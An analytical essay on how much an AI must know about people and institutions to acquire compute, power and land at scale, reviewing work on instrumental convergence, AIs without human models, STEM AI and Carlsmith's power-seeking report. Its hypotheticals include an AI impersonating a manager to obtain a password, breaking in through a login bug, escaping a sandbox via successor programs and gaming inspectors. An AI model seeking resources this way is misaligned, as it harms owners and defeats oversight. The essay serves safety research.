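# How Much an AI Must Know About Human Society to Acquire Resources at Scale

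## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In writing about artificial intelligence, resource acquisition means gaining lasting use of compute (processors and the time to run them), energy, materials, land or money. People, firms and governments already own or rent most of these things on Earth, and they part with them mainly through markets and under laws. Many AI safety researchers expect a capable system to seek more resources whatever its goal. Some have also suggested that an AI would be safer if it knew nothing about people. Together, these ideas raise the question of how much a system ignorant of people could acquire.

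Suppose engineers build an AI that knows only physics and engineering, and instruct it to calculate as many decimal digits of pi as it can. It runs on a hundred machines, and would calculate more digits on a thousand. It knows enough physics to use them, since it understands semiconductors, cooling and power supply at least as well as the people who designed its processors. But the other nine hundred machines belong to a company, which rents some of them to customers and keeps the rest behind a login page and a locked door. Whether the AI could get them depends on what it would have to know, how many machines it is trying to get, and whether it could rely on someone else's knowledge instead.

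### Why more resources help with almost any goal

The usual argument that an AI would seek resources starts from goals that sound harmless. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro argued that even a robot that only plays chess would gain from extra space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), because almost any goal goes better with more of them. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

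In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His examples of final goals include calculating pi and making exactly 32 paperclips, where even after making the paperclips an agent could keep using spare resources to check its count. But he notes that an agent may use more resources acquiring new ones than it gains if it lacks the technology to acquire them efficiently or arrives after its rivals have taken what was available.

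Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the argument mathematically. They divide the universe into n regions and define the agent's utility as a sum over the regions' states: U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. Consider a region the agent is indifferent to, meaning that Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Suppose some course of action in that region returns everything it uses plus something extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If this course of action needs only resources that the agent's plan leaves idle, adding it to the plan cannot lower the agent's utility, and it raises utility whenever the extra resources allow a better plan elsewhere. So the agent has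 a reason to use the region, even if people live there, and no reason of its own to leave it alone.

The agent in this model picks the best of all feasible strategies without having to discover which ones are feasible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say explicitly that they want to describe what a powerful agent would do, "assuming it could find some way to do it", but finding a way is the whole difficulty for the pi system.

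Several philosophers doubt that the argument predicts much even about motives. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and finds that rationality biases it towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis, but shows that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. On his account, the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance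 of absolute or near-absolute power.

These objections concern whether a system would try to acquire resources. What it would need to succeed is a separate question that applies equally when an operator orders the system to expand.

A system also needs some knowledge to try to acquire resources. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes "strategic awareness" a condition for the kind of danger it examines. A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining power over people and over the physical environment. Carlsmith suggests testing for this by asking what would happen if the system had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, fails the test because it models only the game. The pi system is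 an awkward case for this definition because it could answer the first question very well but could make no sense of the second, except perhaps as a question about power failures.

### Human models, and why anyone would leave them out

A human model is any internal representation that lets a system predict what people believe, want or do. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, is mainly about the models that designers put in on purpose, so that an AI can learn human values from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such models can make an AI's work harder to judge. For example, officials might inspect an AI's plan for a new city's transit system. If the AI has learned what people approve of, the plan may look good because the AI has fitted it to the inspectors. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about inspectors, a plan that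 looks good is more likely to be good. They also regard modelling people as very close to manipulating them, since a good psychological model shows which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook.

Domain restriction means limiting what an AI knows or reasons about, for example to physics and engineering, to make it safer. The hope is that people can check the system's work independently and that it will be poorly equipped to deceive them. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an older proposal of this kind, describes an AI that understands material objects extremely well but does not model minds in any detail. If an AI needs knowledge of people to gain resources, domain restriction would also make it less able to gain them.

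Developers do restrict what models learn, but they mostly remove scientific knowledge and leave in knowledge of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering training data to remove material such as virology papers. According to the report, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Knowledge of people is a broad domain, but it appears in nearly everything people write, which makes it hard to decide what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one filter that caught 98 per cent of its target material. Only 44 per cent of what it flagged was target material, and it discarded more than 8 per cent of the training data.

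Cleaning the data may not be enough either, because a system can pick up information about people from data or tasks that do not mention them. This information is called an implicit human model. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. A series of electricity prices would also contain information about people. Prices dip at night and at weekends, so a system that predicts the dips has learned something about the working week.

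There is a theoretical reason to expect this kind of leakage in capable agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. It also proves that an observer can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices. The error in the reconstruction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the agent can achieve all goals of depth n, where depth measures how far ahead a goal requires it to reason. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of a partly random world.

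In the pi system, the agent's environment includes the responses of the company that owns the machines. The theorem therefore implies that an agent able to pursue many different goals there would carry predictions about those responses, whatever its training data left out. But the proof requires that range of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) objects that the required class of goals is unnatural, and studies agents that are optimal for a single reward, which may hold only a partial model of their world. The pi system is closer to this second case, because its only goal is to calculate pi. The theorem also doesn't establish what form the predictions take, since an agent could predict that an account will be closed without any concept of the person who closes it.

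### Three levels of knowledge in one purchase

It helps, then, to ask what kind of knowledge about society a system has, as well as whether it has any. Signal-level, rule-level and mind-level knowledge are working categories, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. The smallest purchase the pi system might make, renting one server, involves all three.

A system has signal-level knowledge when it knows regularities such as prices, delivery times and the behaviour of software interfaces, but not that people produce them. For example, it could learn that a server has a certain hourly price, and that entering a certain string of digits in the payment field makes the server available two minutes later. It could learn this the same way it would learn how a chemical reaction behaves.

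Rule-level knowledge is knowledge of how property, contracts, law and institutions work. For example, a server provider's terms of service may forbid some uses, require a verified account holder and allow the provider to suspend anyone whose payment fails. A system with this knowledge understands that renting a server is different from owning it, that the contract needs a party with the legal capacity to sign, and that the provider can take the server away weeks later if an invoice goes unpaid.

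The fraud reviewer works for the provider and checks new accounts. This one has no history, pays with a foreign card and has run its server at full capacity since the first minute, so she may decide that the card is stolen and cancel the account. Mind-level knowledge is knowledge of what particular people or groups believe and intend, and how they will react. Here it means predicting what she will infer and what explanation would satisfy her. Psychologists call the underlying ability theory of mind. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of what language models can do, defines it as representing and inferring agents' emotions, desires, intentions, perceptual perspectives, knowledge and beliefs. The taxonomy separately lists the ability to understand that someone's belief may be false, which is important here because the reviewer may think a valid card is stolen.

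A system can also treat the same reviewer as a mere signal. Suppose it learns that large orders from new accounts tend to fail and small ones tend to go through. It can then get its orders past her by keeping them small, without representing her at all. On a strict reading of the term, its table of failure rates is a human model, because it predicts something that people do, but few people who worry about manipulation would worry about that table. The table might stop working if the reviewer changed her habits or began looking for accounts that keep their orders suspiciously small.

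### Four routes, and who holds the knowledge

An AI system can get resources in four ways. It can buy them, which includes renting a server. It can take them by theft, by force or by breaking into computers, as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. People who benefit from the system can supply them. Or the system can make everything itself, starting from ore and sunlight, which raises the engineering problem of closure, the share of its own parts and inputs that a production system can make.

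Each route involves people in a different way. Buying requires a willing seller and something to pay with, while owners tend to notice theft and respond to it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade only while they gain more by trading than by taking. That comparison is easy in the model, but a real agent could make it accurately only if it had some idea of how the owners would respond. Knowing only physics would probably not be enough even for self-sufficient production, because on Earth the ore usually lies under land that somebody owns or governs.

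Supply requires the least knowledge of human society. If the digits of pi sell well, the system's operators will rent the nine hundred machines themselves, and the system will gain the use of them just by doing arithmetic. It will keep that use only as long as the operators are willing to pay for the machines.

In that case, somebody other than the AI understood the terms of service and the fraud reviewer. Knowledge can be inside the system or outside it, with the designers, the operators or the institutions around it. An employee with a company card can supply rule-level and mind-level knowledge for a machine that has neither. Designers can write a purchasing program that obeys contract law without any component that understands it. A provider's sign-up page lets a customer accept a long legal agreement by ticking one box, without reading it. Bostrom notes in passing that an agent with reliable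 expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Domain restriction, by definition, acts only on the knowledge inside the system.

Quantity may change all of this. Acquisition is large-scale when it is enough to move prices, draw on public infrastructure or provoke an organised human response. Acquiring one server does none of these things. It doesn't change the price, and nobody at the provider is likely to notice except perhaps the fraud reviewer. But before a customer can draw a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, a utility has to agree to connect them and may have to build new lines. Officials may have to approve the work, and residents can object to it. Suppliers who learn how badly the buyer needs the power can ask for more.

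So acquiring a gigawatt of power may require knowledge that renting a server does not. But a larger purchase does not necessarily require more knowledge. One suspicious reviewer can block a single server rental, while a buyer of a gigawatt can hire lawyers and engineers who have dealt with the same utility for years. It is also unclear where small acquisition ends. If a system rents one server ten thousand times, each purchase is small, but the provider's prices and fraud department will both respond to the total.

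## Arguments about AI that does not model people

Most of the researchers who have written about AI without human models asked whether it would be safer, and few discuss how it would acquire servers or electricity. But they all need some view of what such a system could do in a world that people own and run, and that view has implications for resource acquisition. Researchers are still studying how to restrict AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes work on limiting an AI's autonomy, generality or intelligence, and mentions techniques that make language models less knowledgeable about biological hazards.

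### An expert on matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the behaviorist genie on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. A genie, in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie may model minds only with an approved class of models, none of them very detailed. The summary on Arbital compares it to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads. Such a genie could know that shops close at six, or that most customers pay within a month, without violating the restriction.

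Yudkowsky hoped that this one restriction would reduce several dangers. The AI would be less likely to simulate a person in such detail that the simulation could itself suffer. It would also be worse at manipulating its programmers and at improving itself, and it would not reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. He concedes that the restriction is very severe, but argues that the genie could still be worth building:

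1. An AI can understand material objects and technology extremely well while modelling minds only crudely.
2. Some achievements large enough to change humanity's prospects require only an understanding of objects and technology.
3. Therefore an AI that models minds only crudely could still bring about some of those achievements.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives an example of the technical ability he had in mind, which is inventing and deploying nanotechnology. For resource acquisition, it matters a great deal which of those two verbs we mean. Inventing a molecular machine takes calculation and experiments. Deploying it takes a laboratory, raw materials, electricity and somewhere to put the thing, and somebody already owns all of these. The genie's user could provide them, since a genie works for a user by definition. The second premise is then quite plausible, but only because the user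 supplies the knowledge of society that the genie lacks. If the genie had to find its own laboratory, the premise would need a separate defence, and Yudkowsky doesn't give one. (A machine that could build everything it needed from raw materials might avoid most of the problem, but whether anyone could make such a machine is a question for engineers.)

Yudkowsky sketches two ways to build a genie. Designers might make an AI, perhaps one able to modify itself, that notices when a modelling problem might become a problem about minds and hands it to the approved models. Or they might use a known algorithm that does not improve itself, and shape its abilities so that it never becomes very good at modelling people. Human monitors could then approve each new subject before the AI studied it. Yudkowsky notes that this would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI tried to start a new line of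 inquiry about people every second.

He also considers making an exception for the programmers, so the genie could understand some of what they intend, but not well enough to manipulate them. Such a genie would understand what its programmers wanted it to buy much better than it understood any potential seller.

### Things that people partly affect

The self-monitoring design depends on a detector. Yudkowsky wants it to reliably identify whenever the AI is trying to model a human or anything else "partially affected by humans". On Earth, that second category includes nearly everything an AI might try to acquire.

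The price of copper depends on how much ore the mines produce, whether miners strike, and whether builders expect a good year. A program that predicts the price well is predicting the combined result of those decisions, even if none of its variables stands for a miner or a builder. Power grids depend more directly on physics, which determines how current divides among the lines once the loads are known. But the loads come from people cooking dinner and running factories, and an operator decides which power station to start next. Supply chains are further from physics than grids are. The delivery date of a large transformer depends on how long it takes to wind the coils, but also on how many customers are already waiting and which of them the manufacturer is most reluctant to disappoint.

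A sensitive detector would flag even the genie's own hardware, because committees of people chose its plug shape and supply voltage.

If the detector flags all of this, the genie cannot model the things it would have to buy, and it may not be able to do much engineering either. If the approved class instead includes crude models of economic quantities, such as a price treated as a series of numbers, the genie has signal-level knowledge and could probably buy small amounts at the listed price. It would run into trouble once its orders were large enough to change what sellers did, because the past prices it had learned from would not include their reactions to a buyer of its size. The same restriction might therefore let the genie buy a server but not a power station, depending on where the designers drew the boundary of the approved class, which Arbital does not specify.

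Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, discusses how to make an AI model some part of reality less accurately than it could. He wrote that nobody had investigated how to do this in a way that the AI would preserve when it modified itself, and that one obvious difficulty is that most facts are linked to many others. In the case of aliens, which Arbital discusses, stopping a genie from modelling distant civilisations might not damage the rest of its knowledge, because no aliens are visible and nothing we observe seems to depend on them. By contrast, a model of an electricity market that leaves out people also leaves out demand.

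In a comment below the page on the genie, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the idea was too unlikely to matter to be worth considering until people ran out of urgent things to think about. He would be shocked if people accepted such a "massive efficacy hit" for safety, and thought they would do so only if the world (or a group that had taken it over) was very well coordinated and all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He would take such a failure as a sign of something deeply wrong with the system that would probably cause trouble anyway.

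Christiano's first reason is that the restriction would make an AI much less effective, which would usually make it worse at acquiring resources. For someone worried about runaway acquisition, that is an advantage. However, he does not say how large the loss would be or which tasks it would affect. A genie might still design turbines nearly as well but be almost unable to negotiate for the land to put them on.

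### Why ignorance should reduce manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant make a fuller case in *Thoughts on Human Models*, based partly on bugs. An AI's behaviour depends on what it knows, and a mistake in its design will change that dependence in unintended ways. If the AI knows a great deal about people, its faulty behaviour may depend on what they want and fear. In their toy example, a wrong plus or minus sign makes an AI pursue the opposite of its intended objective. It would be much better for that intended objective to have been solving puzzles than satisfying human preferences. They conclude that the very worst outcomes are more likely from systems trained with human models, because those outcomes depend on information about humans.

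They apply similar reasoning to manipulation, arguing that a good model of human psychology makes it much easier to mislead people, break into supposedly secure computers, and hide activity.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument gives a reason to expect fewer thefts by deception from an AI that does not model people, but it doesn't show that theft requires deception. The system that calculates pi, for example, could try to take the nine hundred machines behind the login page in two ways. It could write to a technician on the night shift, pretending to be his manager, and ask for a password. To do this well, it has to predict what he will believe. It could also find a programming error in the login page that lets in anyone who enters a long enough name, which requires understanding software. Ignorance of people would make the message much less convincing but might not affect the break-in at all.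 It would matter again afterwards, when the company noticed that its machines were busy and began looking for the cause.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about inspection also applies to resources that people hand over voluntarily. If the pi system proposes a larger computing cluster, its operators can trust a safe-looking plan more when the system knows nothing about them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who learns the material with one who studies past exam papers. A high mark is better evidence of knowledge when it comes from the first student.

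But Kumar and Garrabrant admit that an AI's ignorance of people doesn't remove the problem. If inspectors keep rejecting plans that look wrong and having engineers modify the system until the plans look right, they may end up selecting a version whose plans fool them, even if no version knows anything about inspectors. The same thing could happen with resources. If a company gives more machines each year to whichever version of a system writes the most impressive reports, the versions that survive will be good at impressing the company, even if they know nothing about what impresses it. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a system that models its inspectors and optimises against them, because selection operates less often.

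Kumar and Garrabrant list impact measures, which discourage an AI from causing large side effects, among the safety methods that do not rely on human models. But they add that impact measures make most sense for agents operating directly in the real world, and that such agents are likely to require human modelling. This is an important concession for resource acquisition, because an agent that rents its own servers or orders its own solar panels is operating directly in the real world.

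The essay doesn't explain why such agents would need human models. Elsewhere it gives several reasons why human models are useful, mainly that it is hard to specify what people want without them. For example, a planner who knew nothing about passengers would struggle to understand what a good transit system was. But understanding a request is a different problem from getting the means to carry it out. Even with a perfect specification of the railway, the planner would have to deal with landowners along the route, whom the essay doesn't discuss.

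Kumar and Garrabrant think designers should decide early whether an AI will model people, because human modelling is worth doing either very well or not at all. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. Even abstract tasks leak some information about people, so this training may not keep a system ignorant of them. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it could. If it did, the AI would start with no knowledge of contracts or landlords.

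### A scientist in a sandbox

Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these subjects and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a model is computing, to check that it isn't modeling anything outside its sandbox.

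Hubinger allows that a model of this kind could have a use for power. He expects that the best possible STEM AIs, in the limit of training, would have instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans. The plan relies on stopping that kind of thinking before it develops, and he thinks leaving out human models could make this significantly easier.

Hubinger also points out that the sandbox could fail if a model that considers only things inside it creates other models that consider things outside it. He doesn't describe how this would happen, but one way is for researchers to ask a STEM AI for a better learning algorithm, which is a request about mathematics, and then run that algorithm on everything their company has stored, including emails, invoices and contracts. The new program would learn a great deal about people, although the STEM AI that designed it never did. If the new program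 also had goals that more computers would help it achieve, it could look for those computers using all the knowledge that the researchers had kept from the STEM AI.

Checking what the original model thinks about would not reveal this. Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from learning to search for ways to achieve objectives, or they could ensure that any such search is myopic, meaning that it judges outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their later consequences. Both remedies restrict how a system pursues goals, so in this part of the plan ignorance of people only supplements them.

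Hubinger is more optimistic than Christiano about the usefulness of AI that does not model people. He says that confining an AI to technical problems could massively limit its uses, but that protein folding and nanotechnology might bring greater economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI. They might even give whoever controlled the AI a decisive advantage over everyone else. An organisation would then have acquired resources on an enormous scale using an AI that knew nothing about society. The AI itself would get only what its owners chose to spend on it, though they would have good reason to be generous. Hubinger worries that the new technology would also make other advanced AI easier to build, while the STEM AI could not help make those systems safe, because that work involves thinking about humans.

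One reader disagreed and conjectured that useful science needs a human perspective, so a STEM AI would either model humans or be bad at science. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, and Rohin Shah later cited it as one. But people decided that the shapes of proteins were worth predicting. An AI that did not model people would find it much harder to identify valuable problems for itself and get paid for solving them.

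### Shah's objection

Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted most of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning but disagreed with their main conclusion. He thinks AI systems will contain models of people and that researchers should work out how to deal with those models. His first argument uses information theory. Of all the ways an AI could behave, people would want only a few. Each bit of information about what they want halves the number of candidates, so twenty bits would reduce a million candidates to about one. The most useful AI is the one that can obtain and correctly interpret the most bits. But an AI that has a good idea of what people want already understands them very well, perhaps without anyone having intended it. Preventing that understanding would limit how many bits the AI could use, and therefore how well it could perform.

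His second argument is about strategy, and it applies more directly to resources. With some steps made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. Developers will prefer the more useful systems, which have human models, unless somebody can afford to give up the extra performance.
2. Apart from strong global coordination, this could happen if one group made a sudden leap in AI and used it to gain control of what everyone else builds.
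3. Once in control, the group could take its time over safety, so research on avoiding human models matters mainly if the AI has to help win control without them.
4. An AI without human models cannot consider how society will respond to any action it takes.
5. The group would therefore be limited to plans that humans devise, with the AI contributing specific and narrow "superpowers" such as a powerful new technology.

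Shah's intuition is that such a plan would be particularly difficult to carry out, though he says he has no strong argument for this. He also thinks that most of the methods on Kumar and Garrabrant's list only appear to work without human models. In his view, they are arguments that an AI will avoid doing harm, but an AI that was also useful would have to model humans.

The fourth step is too strong. A system that has placed ten thousand small orders can use its records to predict how society will respond to the next one. The step is much more convincing for actions without precedent. There are no past failure rates for taking over the world, and a company that wants to build the largest power station in its region will find few earlier cases to learn from. Other people would also try to work out what the builder was planning, and might change the rules when they did.

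Even if every step of Shah's argument is accepted, it limits who can start the process, not the quantity of resources that can be acquired. An AI that does not model people could take part in a huge acquisition, but somebody who understood society would have to want it and plan it. People have devised plans for acquiring whole countries, and some of those plans would have gone better with a powerful new technology. Shah's conclusion would therefore reassure people who fear an AI acting on its own, but it would be much less reassuring to people who fear what a company or a government would do with the technology.

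### Modelling people by degrees

Garrabrant and Shah returned to the subject in a February 2021 conversation, and Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. In it, Shah stands by his earlier comments. He suggests treating human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10 rather than as something a system either does or doesn't do. His main claim is that a system's place on the scale depends primarily on the task people give it, and much less on whether its training feedback comes from humans.

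In response to Garrabrant, Shah qualifies this by saying that a system will pick up information about its trainers if they judge how it reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. He guesses that this would multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a number he says he made up. He thinks it would add only about 1 per cent for sales or marketing, because those tasks already involve so much information about people.

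The pi system shows why it is difficult to place a system on this scale by its task. Calculating pi belongs near 0, but getting nine hundred more machines from a company that doesn't want to part with them is close to sales and should be near the other end. If the system pursues the machines as a means of calculating pi, we can infer little from the task its designers chose about how much human modelling would be useful to it. We would have to look at the subtasks, which depend on how the system is allowed to get resources. If its operators buy all its machines, it can stay near 0 indefinitely.

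Garrabrant had also changed his main reason for wanting to avoid human models, which was now the difficulty of inspecting what an AI is thinking. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether an AI was modeling its overseers for legitimate reasons or to manipulate them. If that is right, a complete ban on human models would be easier to enforce than a ban on misusing them. But if prices counted as human models, a system that buys its own electricity could not comply with a complete ban, for the reason Yudkowsky's parenthesis suggests.

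Shah agreed that a STEM AI might carry less risk while it was only somewhat smarter than humans, but found it much scarier as its intelligence increased. A system with goals may want more resources before it knows about people, and that gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, which includes people. It might learn about them very quickly and then turn on them. The pi system, for example, might notice that some of its requests for machines fail in a pattern that has nothing to do with semiconductors, and start collecting data on the failures. It would need a source of data and some freedom to experiment, so an AI with neither might want resources for a long time without learning how to get them. Garrabrant answered Shah that he wouldn't want to use STEM AI forever.

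In the discussion afterwards, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, said he had trouble accepting the starting assumption, because an AI that can't interact with people seemed to him unable to compete with other systems, take over the world or solve alignment. Garrabrant replied that he had no good story for how it could under actual physics, but could imagine a universe where it could. If the laws of nature were such that solving a certain mathematical puzzle gave unlimited computing power, a system that knew only mathematics could acquire more compute than every company on Earth put together. His point was that the usefulness of an AI without human models depends on facts about the world as well as facts about intelligence. The knowledge needed to acquire resources also depends on facts about the world, such as who holds the resources (today, computing power comes from factories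 that people own) and what it takes to get them released.

Ben Pace, another participant, thought that advanced technology might be enough even in our universe, and gave the example of someone inventing nuclear weapons in 1800. Shah thought this would be hard to turn into control of the world "unless you're already a big power". He said he would bet against science alone being enough, though probably not at 99 per cent confidence. Pace's example doesn't isolate technical knowledge, because the inventor would presumably also know a good deal about the politics of 1800. An inventor who didn't might not realise whom to threaten, or that a threat could get him anything.

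An AI might gain one kind of knowledge about minds without studying people. Another participant pointed out that a system could use decision theory to reason about agents in general, and attack whoever was running its sandbox without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found this scary, but less so than human modelling, and was unsure whether an AI could do anything very powerful without it. Shah thought that developers who wanted to exclude the reasoning behind such attacks should probably exclude general reasoning about agents too. Such reasoning would be of some use in acquiring resources. A system could infer from abstract bargaining theory that an owner will want something in return, but not that a particular owner wants a footpath kept open.

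### Seeking power and getting it

Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness, from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires a system to understand what gaining power would lead to. Carlsmith says that this awareness comes in degrees. He introduced the condition to identify systems that would seek power for a reason, so it does not establish how much a system must know to gain power, or whether a system could gain power without strategic awareness.

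Carlsmith makes the intended role clearer in a later essay on when AI systems would seek power. In it, he lists what must be true of an AI before it goes "rogue" in the central sense, which involves choosing to seek power because power would help with something else. The AI must make plans, stick to them, and understand the world well enough to recognise routes to power and see why power would be useful. An employee meets these conditions if she thinks of hacking into her company's payment system, weighs the money against the risk of prison, and decides to go ahead. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents satisfy many of them. He also thinks AI systems without this kind of understanding could probably do a large amount of useful intellectual work.

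An AI system could gain resources without modeling people. The clearest example in Carlsmith's report is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The designers rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. The seekers learned to use the ramps to get over the barricades, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning to attribute to these agents. The hiders ended up controlling all the ramps, though they could not have discussed what would happen if they had more of them.

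The experiment is less informative about ignorance of other minds. Locking away a ramp helps the hiders only because the seekers would otherwise use it, so training had given the hiders some information about their opponents, in whatever form. They also had many games to learn it. A buyer of land for a power station might get only one attempt with each owner, and the owners talk to each other.

So an AI needs strategic awareness to seek power deliberately, but not to gain it. How much this matters depends on how often acquiring resources at scale requires a deliberate plan. Carlsmith's list of possible routes includes buying, renting or stealing computing power, selling products, and paying or persuading people to work. He stresses that an AI that seeks power would not trivially get and keep it, since institutions monitor their money and machines, and chip factories are expensive and hard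 to hide. He also expects automated infrastructure to be much easier for an AI to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. If he is right, a system could need to know less about people as the economy becomes more automated, even if the system itself does not change.

Carlsmith's report also contains an example in which no single component has strategic awareness. To automate the planning of a company's chief executive, engineers might use one program to generate plans, a second to predict each plan's effect on earnings, a third to predict whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide it into tasks. Carlsmith regards the combination as strategically aware. Only the third program explicitly models people's judgements, although the second would need to know something about customers. A developer could restrict the program that generates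 plans to pure engineering, and the company might expand just as fast.

### What nobody has counted

Carlsmith thinks that people who argue that an AI will need some ability for a task because humans use it have quite a poor record. His example is self-driving cars, which in 2021 had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need. Similarly, the fact that humans buy land by understanding landowners doesn't show that an AI must do the same. But driving and buying land are very different tasks, so the record doesn't show that an AI could manage without such understanding either.

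Kumar and Garrabrant say that agents in the real world probably need human models, Shah relies on intuition, and Yudkowsky asserts that an expert on matter could do important things. To test these claims, someone would have to vary what a system knows about people while holding its technical ability fixed, and record how much it acquires and who helps it. Nobody in this debate reports doing so. Shah comes closest to a measurement when he estimates, using a made-up number, that a certain kind of feedback would give a physics system ten times as much information about humans.

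## What a buyer or seller must know: economic theory and laboratory markets

Nobody in a large economy knows where all the tin is, who wants it and what each buyer could use instead. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the main economic problem of a society is to make good use of such facts, which are scattered among all its members, and that prices do this while requiring each person to know very little.

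### Buying at the listed price

Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, so people who use tin buy less of it, and some of them switch to substitutes. That makes the substitutes scarcer, so the people who use those economise too. Tens of thousands of people end up economising as they should, though perhaps only a handful know what happened to the tin. Hayek compares the rest to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials, and he thinks it very significant that they don't need to know which of the two causes made tin scarcer.

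A price taker is a buyer or seller too small for its own trades to change the price. If Hayek is right, a price taker may need only signal-level knowledge to decide how much to buy. The pi system could watch the hourly price of a server and rent one whenever the price fell below what an hour of calculation was worth to it. The price might have fallen because a film studio had finished its special effects, but the system wouldn't need to know that, or even that films exist.

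However, the tin users in this example already run businesses with suppliers, bank accounts and premises, so they need the price only to decide how much tin to use. Someone without these can't learn how to get them from the price of tin.

Hayek thought people also manage with little understanding in life outside markets. He wrote that we constantly use "formulas, symbols, and rules whose meaning we do not understand" and so benefit from knowledge we don't have ourselves. This suggests that a buyer may be able to obey the rules of property and contract without rule-level knowledge, as long as the rules come in a form it can follow.

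### Knowledge that prices leave out

In the same essay, Hayek defends a kind of knowledge that prices do not carry, knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper earns his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows almost nothing except temporary opportunities. Hayek complains that people look down on this knowledge because it isn't scientific, although finding a use for an idle machine can be worth as much as inventing a better one. He also says that knowledge of people is valuable in every occupation. Statistics can't capture all of this, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may decide whether a deal is worth making.

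Some of the machines that the pi system wants could be available in this way. Perhaps forty of the machines behind the locked door have been idle since a project ended in March, and the manager would rent them out at half the usual rate to anyone who asked before she sold them. No price list includes them. A system might discover from the building's electricity use that the machines were idle, but it would probably have to ask to learn that the manager would accept half price, because that is a fact about a person rather than a machine.

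Two later lines of economic theory explain why some purchases involve so many questions. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market has costs, now called transaction costs, because somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm avoids some of these costs by hiring people who agree to follow instructions, within limits, so that nobody has to negotiate a new contract for every task.

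Oliver Williamson later worked out that transactions are likely to be expensive when one side has to invest in something worth much less outside the deal, when the future is uncertain, and when either side might exploit the other's dependence. Suppose a manufacturer agrees to build a cooling plant that fits only the pi system's machines. The plant costs $6 million to build, the agreed price is $7 million, and anyone else would pay only $2 million for the parts. Once the plant is finished, the buyer can find fault with it and offer $3 million. The manufacturer would lose $3 million by accepting but $4 million by refusing. A manufacturer that expects this will ask for a large deposit or refuse the job, unless it has some reason to trust the buyer. The buyer has a similar worry, because its machines are useless without cooling and the manufacturer could hold back the plant to get a higher price.

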